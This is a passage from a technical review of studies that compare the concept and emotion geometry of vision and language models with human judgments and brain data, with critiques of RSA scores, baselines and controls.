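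Two experts then judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", mainly about meaning, such as "food", or a mixture. They didn't know which dimensions came from people. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same bias. The bias was weaker but still present in CLIP, which learns to match images with text.

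Taken one at a time, the network's dimensions looked quite humanlike. The researchers highlighted the parts of an image that drove each dimension, generated images that scored as high as possible on it, and edited the color, shape and background of existing images. The results largely matched the names people had given the dimensions.

A direct comparison of the network's dimensions with human ones, however, found uneven matches. The best had correlations of up to 0.80, but the rest were progressively worse. On the dimension related to animals, the network gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. A dimension for stringy things also included objects that weren't stringy, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

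The researchers also removed dimensions one at a time to find which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable share of cases, the network and people made the same choice for different reasons. Given a dog, a wolf and a car, for example, people might reject the car because it isn't an animal, while a network might reject it because it isn't furry. Dujmović and colleagues had warned about this problem, but here it occurred in an ordinary network that hadn't been trained on planted pixels.

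One result supports the overall score. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to reproduce 95% of its match with the human space, so the match didn't depend on just a few dimensions. Chen and Bonner, by contrast, found that 10 dimensions or even 5 were enough in their comparison with brain scans. The two findings may be compatible. The method used for VGG-16 allows no negative values and pushes most values to zero, so each dimension tends to represent one kind of thing, such as food. Without these restrictions, a single dimension can separate all living things from all objects, which might take many dimensions with the VGG-16 method.

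This study supports the claim that the network's geometry is moderately similar to people's, but it is direct evidence against the claim that the two rely on the same features. It is less informative about newer models, which learn from much more varied data. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a vision model's training data and training task affected its agreement with people much more than its size or architecture did. The networks represented food and animals well but did badly on royal and sports-related objects. A crown and a throne look little alike, so a network that relies on appearance would have trouble grouping them.

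The results of Studdiford and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their language models agreed with people less about animals and food than about furniture and containers. However, the researchers measured agreement within each category, which doesn't depend on separating animals from everything else.

### Word meanings, property by property

Comparing one named property at a time gives more direct evidence about features than comparing whole spaces. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate each of about 4,442 words on up to 18 properties, with the same instructions that people had received in two earlier rating studies.

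Seven properties, such as how pleasant, large or concrete the thing is, were not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, for example how strongly people experience the thing by smell. The other five concerned actions with different parts of the body.

Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people, and people with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

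| Kind of property | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

All the sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4. The other models fell short of human agreement on every one of those properties.

They also ran RSA separately for the three groups of properties. For the two Google models, the correlation with people was about 0.24 lower for sensory properties than for those in the first row, and about 0.22 lower for motor ones. For the two OpenAI models, it was only 0.02 lower for sensory properties but 0.21 lower for motor ones. The OpenAI models' weakness on sensory properties, which was clear in the individual ratings, therefore barely showed up in RSA. This may be because RSA combines all six senses into a single distance, so good agreement on a sense that varies a lot can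 hide poor agreement on smell or taste.

The study has better controls than most. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how concrete each word is, and the models gave similar ratings when tested against other published word lists. All these human ratings are public, so the models may have seen some of them during training. But memorization alone doesn't easily explain the results, because the sensory and motor ratings were public too.

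GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on properties related to vision, which Xu and colleagues link to its training on images. The strength of a property's relation to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement, but only 26% for Gemini and PaLM. The models in each pair also differ in many other ways. Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from training on images across their 77 models. After they accounted for other differences between the models, training on images predicted slightly worse agreement with humans.

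*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* tested whether a model's sensory and motor ratings can replace people's when ambiguous words appear in context. GPT-4's ratings captured which properties tend to go together. They also reproduced the finding that unrelated meanings of a word, like the two meanings of "bat", differ more than related ones. But the link in the human data between sensory strength and which meaning of a word is dominant was weaker in GPT-4's ratings and appeared with only one measure of sensory strength.

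Abstract concepts provide another test, because people connect them with bodily feelings, social situations and emotions. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed the properties of concepts, this time with 21 language models. It found a large and consistent gap between what the models and people connected with abstract concepts.

They also looked inside Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features related to the senses, internal states and social life. A model can therefore encode the kind of feature that people rely on without using it as people do when it describes a concept, though the evidence here is better that the models have such features than that they use them as people do.

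### Figurative language

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied 240 sentences, including conventional and emotional sentences, jokes, idioms, sarcastic remarks and Gen Z slang. Half were altered versions, such as "eat the bullet" instead of "bite the bullet". Four language models and 211 people rated sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence is sarcastic or loud.

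For the direct comparison, the researchers averaged the ratings in each category and correlated the 40 averages for people with the 40 averages for a model. For RSA, they calculated the distances between individual sentences. The table gives the overall scores for two versions of the instructions.

| Model | Direct comparison | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.63, 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68, 0.71 | 0.61, 0.65 |
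| Mistral-7B | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.49, 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.49, 0.19 |

RSA gave the lower score in every case except Llama with the first instructions. Bollepally and colleagues take this as a sign that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations. But both scores come from the same ratings, so the gap between them isn't evidence about activations.

The direct score and RSA measure different things, so the gap isn't clear evidence of a deeper disagreement in the ratings. If a model gave every idiom the same 40 ratings, and these equalled the human averages for idioms, its direct score for idioms would be perfect even though it couldn't tell one idiom from another. RSA is a harder test because it depends on the differences between sentences.

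Converting ratings to distances also lowers correlations. If a model's ratings have a correlation of ρ with people's on each question, the expected correlation between squared distances is only ρ², assuming the ratings are normally distributed and the questions are independent and equally variable. For ρ = 0.74, that is 0.55. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the table, because the direct scores there come from category averages, but it shows why an RSA score of 0.63 isn't surprisingly low.

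The differences between kinds of sentences are more informative, because both sides of the comparison are RSA scores. Agreement was generally higher for conventional and emotional sentences than for idioms, jokes and slang. The meaning of an idiom doesn't follow from its words, so a model that relies on literal meanings would do worse on idioms. Larger models didn't consistently do better. In Google's Gemma series, the newest and largest model reached 0.71 for sarcasm and 0.69 for slang, but agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series.

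### Comparisons with brain activity

Studies that compare models with the brain can use either the models' answers or their activations. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) used answers. They had 20 people and five language models rate 766 Chinese words on ten properties, such as animacy, space and emotion. They also recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to them.

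The researchers estimated how the speaker's brain activity followed each property from word to word, and used these estimates to predict the listeners' activity. Ratings from all five models predicted it about as well as human ratings did, but the properties contributed in different ways. A classifier could distinguish the patterns based on human ratings from those of every model, and animacy differed the most. Ratings can therefore predict brain activity about equally well without having the same structure.

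Unusually, their RSA compares the ten properties, not the words. Two properties are close if the same words tend to score high on both. The property that stood apart most clearly from the others was space in people's ratings and animacy in the models' ratings. Later models in the series were closer to people. Ten items give only 45 distances, though, so one unusual property can have a large effect on the score.

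Hong and colleagues accounted for the sounds of the words and compared their results with those from ratings assigned to the same words at random. This rules out effects of sound and timing. But random ratings are also unrelated to how common or predictable a word is, so outperforming them doesn't show that the words' meanings produced the match.

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans with activations from 15 models. The scans came from 17 people who saw a word for each of 180 concepts presented in three ways: in a sentence, with a picture, and in a cloud of related words. Three brain regions responded to a concept in much the same way across all three presentations. Distances between concepts in the models correlated significantly with distances in these regions.

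The activations also predicted brain activity better in areas with more consistent responses, even where the brain responded only weakly to language. The match is therefore less likely to come only from how people process written sentences. However, the dataset's 180 concepts were chosen by grouping word vectors, so they differ in ways that simple word statistics capture well. This may make a match with language models easier to find.

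*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also used activations, recorded while models inferred a concept from context. The activations predicted people's judgments and closely matched brain activity. The researchers conclude that humanlike concepts can emerge from predicting text, without experience of the world.

The two studies of activations are the most direct evidence here that language models have a partly humanlike internal geometry, but they are weaker evidence about why. One possible reason is that the training text reflects the bodies, senses and social lives of the people who wrote it. Ramidi and Scharp are sympathetic to the idea that brains and AI systems share a common structure of meaning, but they point out that this structure could come from how human brains process information, from the environments people live in, or from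 the algorithms that produce the vectors.

### Training models toward human judgments

The studies so far only observe geometry. Another approach is to change it and see what happens, as Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did with vision models:

1. They adjusted the representations of a large vision model, the teacher, to fit people's odd-one-out choices. It then predicted 61.7% of new choices, where the best possible score was about 66.7%.
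2. They used the teacher to judge a very large number of new sets of three photographs.
3. They trained other vision models to make the same judgments as the teacher.

They also collected new human choices at different levels of detail. When the three images came from very different categories, such as a dog, a fish and a chair, the original models matched the most common human choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. After training, they matched it 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 62% agreement among people. When all three images came from one category, training raised the models' scores from 46–63% to 59–63%.

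The original models did much better when two images came from one category and the third from another. Those trained to classify images or match them with text got at least 82% right. They could tell that two dogs belong together, but they were poor at judging whether dogs are more like fish or chairs. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, probably because of their color, texture or background. Further training moved the lizards closer to other animals.

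The new geometry also helped with other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four models on ten sets of images, with only one labeled example per category. Training improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. The models also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, and accuracy on photographs that often fool AI models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The four models' uncertainty also became more humanlike. For very different categories, its correlation with how long people took to decide rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

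Distances should matter when there is only one example per category. If the only labeled animal is a lizard, a classifier is more likely to recognize a dog as an animal when lizards and dogs are close together. But these tests mostly added a new classifier to the model's representations, so they show that the new geometry is easier to use, but not that the original models used their geometry as people do.

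Some of the improvement may also come from the teacher itself, which was already a powerful vision model before it was adjusted to human choices. The other models could learn things from it that are unrelated to human judgments. The best comparison would be to train the same models with the unadjusted teacher.

### Where agreement drops, and what is often missing

The table lists the main studies by the kind of model data they used. Its third column gives the strongest conclusion each study supports.

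| Study | Model data | What it supports | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Answers | Similar overall geometry | Similar task for models and people |
| *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* | Activations | Moderately similar geometry, partly different features | Comparison of individual dimensions |
| Xu and colleagues | Answers | Similar ratings on some properties | Agreement among people |
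| Bollepally and colleagues | Answers | Similar geometry for some kinds of sentences | Separate scores for each kind |
| Hong and colleagues | Answers | Equal prediction of brain activity, different structure | Sounds and timing of words |
| Ryskina and colleagues | Activations | Distances related beyond chance | Concepts shown in three forms |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Activations | Changing the geometry can improve performance | Before-and-after comparison |

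Agreement tends to be high for common objects and for properties that people often put into words, such as how pleasant something is. It is lower for smell, taste and movement, and for idioms and slang. It also drops when researchers compare individual dimensions instead of whole spaces. Vision models can sort objects into categories without arranging those categories the way people do.

The most useful control for language models would often be a simple comparison with older word vectors. If FastText scores nearly as high as a large language model on the same items, the score gives little information about what the large model has learned beyond word statistics. Studdiford et al. and Schiekiera et al. both included FastText, but many studies compare language models only with people or with each other.

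Tests that account for related items, such as shuffling only within categories, are also rare, even though Xu's 4,442 words and the 1,854 objects include many that are closely related.

Almost none of these studies changes a model's activations to see whether its judgments change. Schiekiera and colleagues propose altering or removing particular activations and checking whether the model's word associations shift as predicted. If removing a feature for animacy left a model's judgments about animals and vehicles unchanged, that feature could not explain why those judgments resemble people's.

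## Emotion geometry in language models

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which is how pleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how intense or activated they are. Joy and terror, for example, are both high in arousal but differ in valence. In 2026, several research groups reported that language models arrange emotions along the same two dimensions. Most of these groups studied the models' activations, and some ran controls that the comparisons in the previous section usually lacked.

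The best-known source of the claim is a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, who did not release their code or data. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) rebuilt their procedure and ran it on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The base version was trained to predict text but not trained further as an assistant.

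### From stories to axes

The procedure has five steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Each story had to convey a character's emotion without naming it.
2. Gemma processed every story. Hollowell averaged its activations at layer 31 of 46 over all tokens from the 50th onward, since the emotion should be clear by then.
3. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. This difference of means gives a vector that describes how stories about guilt, for example, differ from the average story.
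4. To remove influences unrelated to emotion, Hollowell took 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of their variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.
5. Principal component analysis then found the directions along which the 171 vectors vary most.

The human ratings came from a 1977 study by James Russell and Albert Mehrabian, in which 300 people rated 151 emotion terms. Forty-five of these terms are also among the 171 emotions. The table compares the results with those that Hollowell cites for Claude.

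| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of the first component with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second component with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The correlations for Gemma are uncertain because they are based on only 45 words. Their 95% intervals run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, so the differences between the two models could easily be due to chance. The first component was almost unrelated to arousal and the second to valence.

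The result is striking because the analysis found the two components without using any human ratings. But it's narrower than the claim that models arrange emotions as people do. The comparison with people covers only these two components, which hold about 40% of the variance. The human data also consist of two ratings per word, valence and arousal, rather than judgments of how different the emotions are. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so they lie close together on these two scales, although people rarely confuse them. Psychologists disagree about whether valence and arousal are enough to describe emotional experience.

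Hollowell also reports a higher figure, 0.907, for how well the similarity between each pair of emotion vectors matches the correlation between activations along those vectors in ordinary text. This comparison uses no human data, and much of the agreement probably follows from arithmetic. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.987), so text that scores high on one will nearly always score high on the other.

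### What the static embeddings already contain

A language model looks up a vector for each token before its first layer runs. This vector, called a static embedding, is the same wherever the token appears. As a baseline, Hollowell averaged the static embeddings of the tokens in each story and then built emotion vectors exactly as before. Averaging ignores word order, so "she laughed until she cried" and "she cried until she laughed" give the same result.

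| | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the first component with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second component with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

Hollowell compared the full tables of similarities between emotions and found that the static embeddings agreed with layer 31 at 0.882. This compares two stages of the same model, not the model with people. The first 12 layers averaged 0.887, so by this measure they hardly changed the arrangement of the emotions.

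The likely explanation is vocabulary. A story about fear contains different words from a story about joy, even if it never names the emotion, and the static embeddings already place words with related uses close together. A second study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), includes an even simpler baseline that represents each emotion by the words in its stories. Using stories on half of the topics to identify the emotions in stories on the other half, the baseline picked the right emotion out of 171 about 88% of the time, compared with 0.6% for guessing. Removing single-word emotion names from the text made no difference.

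So a large part of the emotion geometry comes from which words Claude uses for each emotion and what Gemma's embedding table encodes about those words. This part doesn't require the model to infer what is happening to a character. It still reflects some knowledge of emotions, since Gemma learned its embedding table from text, and knowing which words go with fear is part of knowing about fear. But older and much simpler word vectors have a similar structure. Hollowell cites a 2016 study by Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury that found valence, but not arousal, among the main components of such vectors.

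The layers strengthen the match with valence and arousal ratings. By squared correlation, the first component accounts for 23% of the variation in valence ratings before any layer has run and 52% at layer 31. For arousal, the second component goes from 3% to 45%. The overall agreement of 0.882 barely reflects this change, because the largest dimensions dominate a score of this kind and a smaller one can change completely without lowering it much. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the static embeddings already had nearly everything, including an arousal axis.

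The second study repeated the baseline in six Gemma 2 models, covering three sizes with and without assistant training. The static embeddings' correlation with valence was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all six, and their correlation with arousal was never significant. In the four smaller models, however, the valence correlation was close to zero before the cleanup with neutral dialogues, evidently because other properties of the text dominated the raw vectors.

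The six models' emotion geometries agreed at over 0.99, but this is limited evidence for a universal arrangement because all six models come from one family and processed the same stories. Even with static embeddings alone, Hollowell fitted a rotation from one model to another that matched every emotion left out of the fit with its counterpart.

### Why arousal did not count as replicated

Gemma's correlation with arousal was slightly higher than Claude's, but Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated. Hollowell also required an axis to remain stable when the number of emotions or the layer changed, which was true of valence but not of arousal.

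When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer fell on the second component in two thirds of the sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Arousal's correlation with the second component also varied across layers, from −0.28 at layer 10 to 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It became reliably positive only from layer 27 onward.

The second and third components hold similar amounts of variance, 13.4% and 11.6% at layer 31. When two components are this close, a small change in the data can mix them or swap their order. At layer 26, the second component had an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, but the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71. Gemma therefore carried information about arousal before arousal had its own component. "Not replicated" here means that arousal isn't a stable axis, not that Gemma fails to represent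 it.

The later study of six models used an easier test. A model passed if both correlations were significant and the one for arousal was weaker. All six passed, with arousal correlations from 0.36 to 0.67. In the smallest base model, the arousal correlation rose from 0.50 at layer 17 to 0.66 at layer 18, an increase almost as large as the difference between that model and the largest one.

The correlation with arousal also depends on which model wrote the stories. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They then extracted emotion vectors from both models using each set of stories. With the stories by Apertus, the correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model. With the stories by Gemma, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma,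 so the choice of stories mattered far more than the model the vectors came from.

Valence did better, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. These are the highest values across dozens of layers, though, and the layer-by-layer profiles differ a lot. In Apertus, valence was almost absent from the first component until halfway through the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by Apertus, the correlation peaked at 0.79, fell to nearly zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2. Yet the CKA score between any two of Gemma-4-E4B's layers was at least 0.73. The overall geometry can therefore look stable even when its main axis stops tracking valence.

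### Shuffling the names of emotions

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had labeled with emotions. They asked each model to name the emotion in a comment and kept the activations from correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and used its accuracy on new examples as the distance between the emotions. (Results were similar with cosine distances.)

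They used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions for each layer. They rotated and rescaled each map to fit human valence and arousal ratings of 17 emotion labels, and measured how much of the variance in the ratings it explained. Finally, they shuffled the labels 2,000 times to see how well a map would fit by chance.

The fit was significant in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, and 34 of the 80 layers of the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. If each test had a 5% false positive rate, we would expect about two significant layers in Gemma by chance, so chance is a poor explanation for 36. But adjacent layers have similar activations, so the 36 results aren't independent.

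The shuffle also treats the emotion labels as exchangeable, but they aren't, because they include near-synonyms such as sadness, grief and disappointment. As with the brown animals and red vehicles, a single division could be enough to produce a significant result. A model that encoded only whether an emotion is pleasant could get one without distinguishing joy from relief or anger from sadness.

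A two-way division can also produce a high correlation with valence. If people's ratings are spread evenly from very unpleasant to very pleasant, a component with two values, one for each half of the scale, has a correlation of 0.87 with them. Gemma's correlation of 0.72 therefore doesn't require a graded representation of how pleasant each emotion is. Hollowell suspects that a milder version of this effect contributed to Claude's higher correlation, because the most pleasant emotions form a separate cluster in the published plot for Claude. In Gemma, the pleasant emotions are spread out more gradually, and the most pleasant ones don't form a separate cluster.

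Hollowell tested significance by shuffling the 45 rated words in the same way, and none of 5,000 shuffles matched the real correlations. For 45 independent words, any correlation above about 0.29 is significant at the 5% level. If near-synonyms reduced the 45 words to the equivalent of ten independent ones, the threshold would be about 0.63. The correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 would still exceed it, as would the valence correlations in all six Gemma 2 models, but the arousal correlations in the other five models would not. Ten is only a guess, but this comparison suggests that the valence result is robust and the arousal result much less so.

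Neither Hollowell nor Choi and Weber restricted the shuffles to emotions of the same kind. Shuffling only among the unpleasant emotions, for example, would test whether a model orders them as people do.

### Axes fitted to ratings

In the studies by Hollowell and by van der Ben and colleagues, the components came from the activations alone. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead fitted their axes to the model's own ratings. They built vectors for 27 emotions from labeled texts and asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal. They then used regression to find the combinations of principal components that best predicted these ratings.

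In Llama 3.1-8B, the fitted axes correlated at 0.97 with the valence ratings and 0.87 with the arousal ratings. These figures mean less than they seem to, because the regression was fitted to those same ratings, and with enough components a regression can match any 27 numbers, including random ones. Without fitting, the first component correlated at 0.89 with valence, but no single component correlated above 0.54 with arousal. This fits Hollowell's finding that arousal often has no component of its own in sets of 27 emotions.

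In a more demanding test, Sun and colleagues also applied the fitted axes to 44,728 English words that people had rated. At the best layers, the words' positions on the axes correlated with people's ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounted for only about 5% of the variation in arousal ratings. They say that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't provide. That may well be true, but people also rated the words without being given a situation.

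### Comparisons of six emotions

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three models that process both images and text. They extracted emotion vectors from three sets of stories, two sets of photographs of faces, and two sets of artificial images. Across the 21 combinations of model and source, the median correlation was 0.90 between the first component and human valence, and 0.58 between the second component and arousal.

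The valence figure is higher than Hollowell's, but it's based on only six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Suppose people rate happiness at 0.8, surprise at 0.3 and each of the other four at −0.6. A component that only separates happiness from the other five emotions then has a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings. High correlations can also easily arise by chance with six values, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The median for arousal is well below that threshold.

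The more informative result concerns the sources. RSA on six emotions uses just 15 distances, but the contrast was large. When two models processed the same source, the median RSA correlation between their emotion geometries was 0.95. When one model processed two different sources, it was 0.66. One set of face photographs placed disgust near happiness and fear near anger, and its median correlation with the other sources was only 0.04. (The study's CKA scores are hard to interpret, because with only six items and 4,096 units the chance score is close to 1.)

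Van der Ben and colleagues found the same kind of dependence for arousal. Their result suggests that a model doesn't have a single emotion geometry. Researchers measure the arrangement of particular stories or pictures, and different material can give a different arrangement in the same model.

*Meandering on Manifolds*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, also compares six emotions in Llama 3.1 8B with human ratings, but it only shows two plots side by side and doesn't measure how well they agree. Goodfire's explanation for the resemblance is that people with emotions wrote the training text. The results for static embeddings fit this explanation well.

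### Which claims the evidence supports

There is good evidence for a version of the first of the four claims that researchers use similarity scores to support. The main direction along which emotion vectors vary is related to human valence ratings beyond chance, in models from several developers and with several kinds of stories and images. For arousal, the relationship is real in some models, but it depends heavily on the layer, the stories and the number of emotions.

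The second claim, that the overall geometry is similar to people's, remains mostly untested. The highest scores come from comparing a model with itself or with other models. The comparisons with people use valence and arousal ratings, which can't show whether a model and people agree about the difference between anger and fear, or between guilt and shame. A direct test would collect people's judgments of how different the emotions are and compare them with all the distances between emotions in the model. Choi and Weber found a similar V-shaped arrangement of emotions in brain recordings from 123 people who watched video clips, but they say this isn't evidence of shared encoding.

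On the third claim, the models probably encode some feature close to valence. It might be pleasantness itself or a simpler property of the words that appear in pleasant and unpleasant stories. The simpler property is a serious candidate because static embeddings also produce strong results. The case for arousal as a shared feature is weaker. Geometry can't settle the fourth claim, that models use these features as people do. Some of these researchers also gathered a different kind of evidence by changing activations along emotion directions and observing what the models then wrote.

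Similar axes also don't show that a model feels anything. The 1977 table of ratings has exactly the valence and arousal geometry that people reported, because it consists of their reports, but nobody thinks the table has feelings. Sun and colleagues explicitly say that they use the psychological framework as a modeling choice, not as a claim about what models experience. These comparisons can't determine whether a model has feelings, because it might have this geometry without feelings or have feelings with a very different geometry.

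## What evidence would support a claim of shared concepts

Many different features can produce a high RSA score, so a claim that a model and people share a concept needs evidence that would differ if their features differed. Researchers can look for such evidence by changing the items, scoring simpler systems for comparison, matching features individually, or altering the model's activations.

### Items on which rival features disagree

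The easiest test is to compare the systems on items whose features vary independently. In the earlier example of ten brown animals and ten red vehicles, a system that encodes only whether an item is alive and one that encodes only its color produce identical distances between items. If the set instead contains five each of brown animals, red animals, brown vehicles and red vehicles, the correlation between the two systems' distances falls from 1 to −0.06.

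If a model's match with people drops sharply on the mixed set, color, or something that varied with it, was producing the score. If the match holds, the researcher can rule out color, but the model might still rely on legs or fur.

Sentences are harder to balance, because they have so many properties. Wu and Khosla developed a method called Counterfactual RSA that edits the items instead:

1. Calculate the distances between the original sentences in models A and B, and correlate them as in ordinary RSA.
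2. Edit every sentence to change one property, such as who did what to whom, while keeping most of the words.
3. In model B, calculate the distance between each original sentence xᵢ and the edited version g(xⱼ) of every other sentence.
4. Correlate these new distances with model A's original ones.

If the score depends on the edited property, the second correlation should be lower than the first. Wu and Khosla tested four properties, using 750 sentence pairs for each.

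| Property | Example of an edit | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical scope | "Nobody is riding" becomes "A person is riding" | Falls from 0.43 to 0.18 |
| Event roles | "The president advised the doctor" becomes "The doctor advised the president" | Almost none |
| Syntax | "which athlete the team had recruited" becomes "which team the athlete had joined" | Almost none |
| Discourse | Two sentences about kicking a ball swap places | Almost none |

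Wu and Khosla conclude that the models' agreement about logical scope depends on the meaning of the sentences, while their agreement on the other three sets depends largely on shared words.

The small drops could occur even if the models encode event roles, because most of the distances are between sentences about different things. Swapping the president and the doctor hardly changes how far the sentence is from one about a bicycle, and people would probably judge it the same way. So the result shows only that the score doesn't depend on event roles. A better test of whether the models encode them would put both versions in the same set, along with a paraphrase such as "The doctor got advice from the president", and check which version the paraphrase is closer to.

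The large drop also has more than one possible explanation. The edit for logical scope replaces "Nobody" with "A person", while the edit for event roles keeps every word. The change in vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the drop grows between the first layer and the middle of the network. But Wu and Khosla acknowledge that their edits can change several properties at once, so the test doesn't identify the cause.

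In a related experiment, one model received the original sentences and the other received altered ones. Paraphrasing lowered the score only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22, so the agreement depends on more than which words are present.

All these results compare models with other models, but human judgments could take the place of model A. People could judge how similar the original sentences are, and the researcher could then check whether editing the sentences lowers a language model's match with those judgments.

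### What simpler systems score

Wu and Khosla gave pairs of models the same lists of invented words. The models' distances still correlated at 0.31, although there were no familiar concepts for them to share. This is a useful baseline because it shows how much agreement is possible without shared concepts.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, used baselines to study 23 language models from six families. They put about 300 words into short prompts, such as ones about the feelings a word evokes, and compared the models using a version of CKA that corrects for network width. At matching depths, CKA scores stayed above 0.7 for most of the pairs they plotted.

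The first baseline was the match between language models and Word2Vec or GloVe, two older sets of word vectors similar to FastText. The second was the agreement between models when the words were scrambled across the prompts, so that models received the same words in meaningless contexts. Real prompts gave higher agreement between models than either baseline at every layer, and the gap between real and scrambled prompts grew with depth.

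This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much agreement would remain after removing what Word2Vec already captures. Models might also disagree more about scrambled text because each processes nonsense differently. The p-values (below 0.0001) are weaker evidence than they look, because the same models appear in many of the pairs.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether context changes concepts in similar ways across models. For about 1,000 words, they measured how a word's activation vector shifts when a neutral prompt is replaced with one about a topic such as feelings. They then predicted each word's shift in one model by averaging the shifts of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had shifted similarly in a second model. These predictions were clearly more accurate than predictions made with shuffled weights. This kind of agreement is stricter than similarity in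 position because the words must also shift in related ways. But the study included no people, so it supports claims only about models.

It also had no untrained networks, another common baseline. An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one but random weights. If it matches people equally well, the match can't be due to anything the trained network learned.

Even a comparison with an untrained network can give a result that depends on the analysis. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with brain scans of three people. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network matched the scans better than a normally trained one, while the trained network did better in a later area that responds to objects. The paper now carries a notice that the V1 result is not robust to the choice of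 analysis. According to *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026), which network matches V1 better depends on how the data are normalized.

A network trained only on crude distinctions would be a harder baseline to beat. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that such networks develop representations that resemble people's, measured mainly by representational similarity analysis (RSA). Fine distinctions may emerge even from coarse training, or the RSA score may mostly reflect coarse distinctions. Either way, a high score doesn't show that a network needed training on detailed categories.

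If a model matches human concept spaces better than a baseline does, that rules out only the baseline's explanation for the similarity. A model that fails to beat the baseline may still have the concept, since people may also learn part of a concept from which words occur together.

### Matching features one by one

If two systems share features, researchers should be able to find the same features in both. They can look for features in neural networks with sparse autoencoders, the method used to find sensory and social features in Gemma.

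*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things researchers may mean by a match. The first is translation, where the features of one network can be used to reconstruct the activations of another. The second is concept consistency, where each feature in one network has a counterpart in the other that is equally active for the same inputs.

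Two systems' representations can be perfectly translatable into each other even if their individual features don't match. For example, one system might encode a rectangle's width and height, and another its perimeter and its width minus its height. Either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, but no feature in one system corresponds to a single feature in the other.

Dhimoila and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three vision models that had processed the same photographs. All the autoencoders learned to reconstruct each model's own activations, and some also learned translation, concept consistency, or both. The scores combine several tests, most of which involve intervening on the features.

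| Added training goal | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
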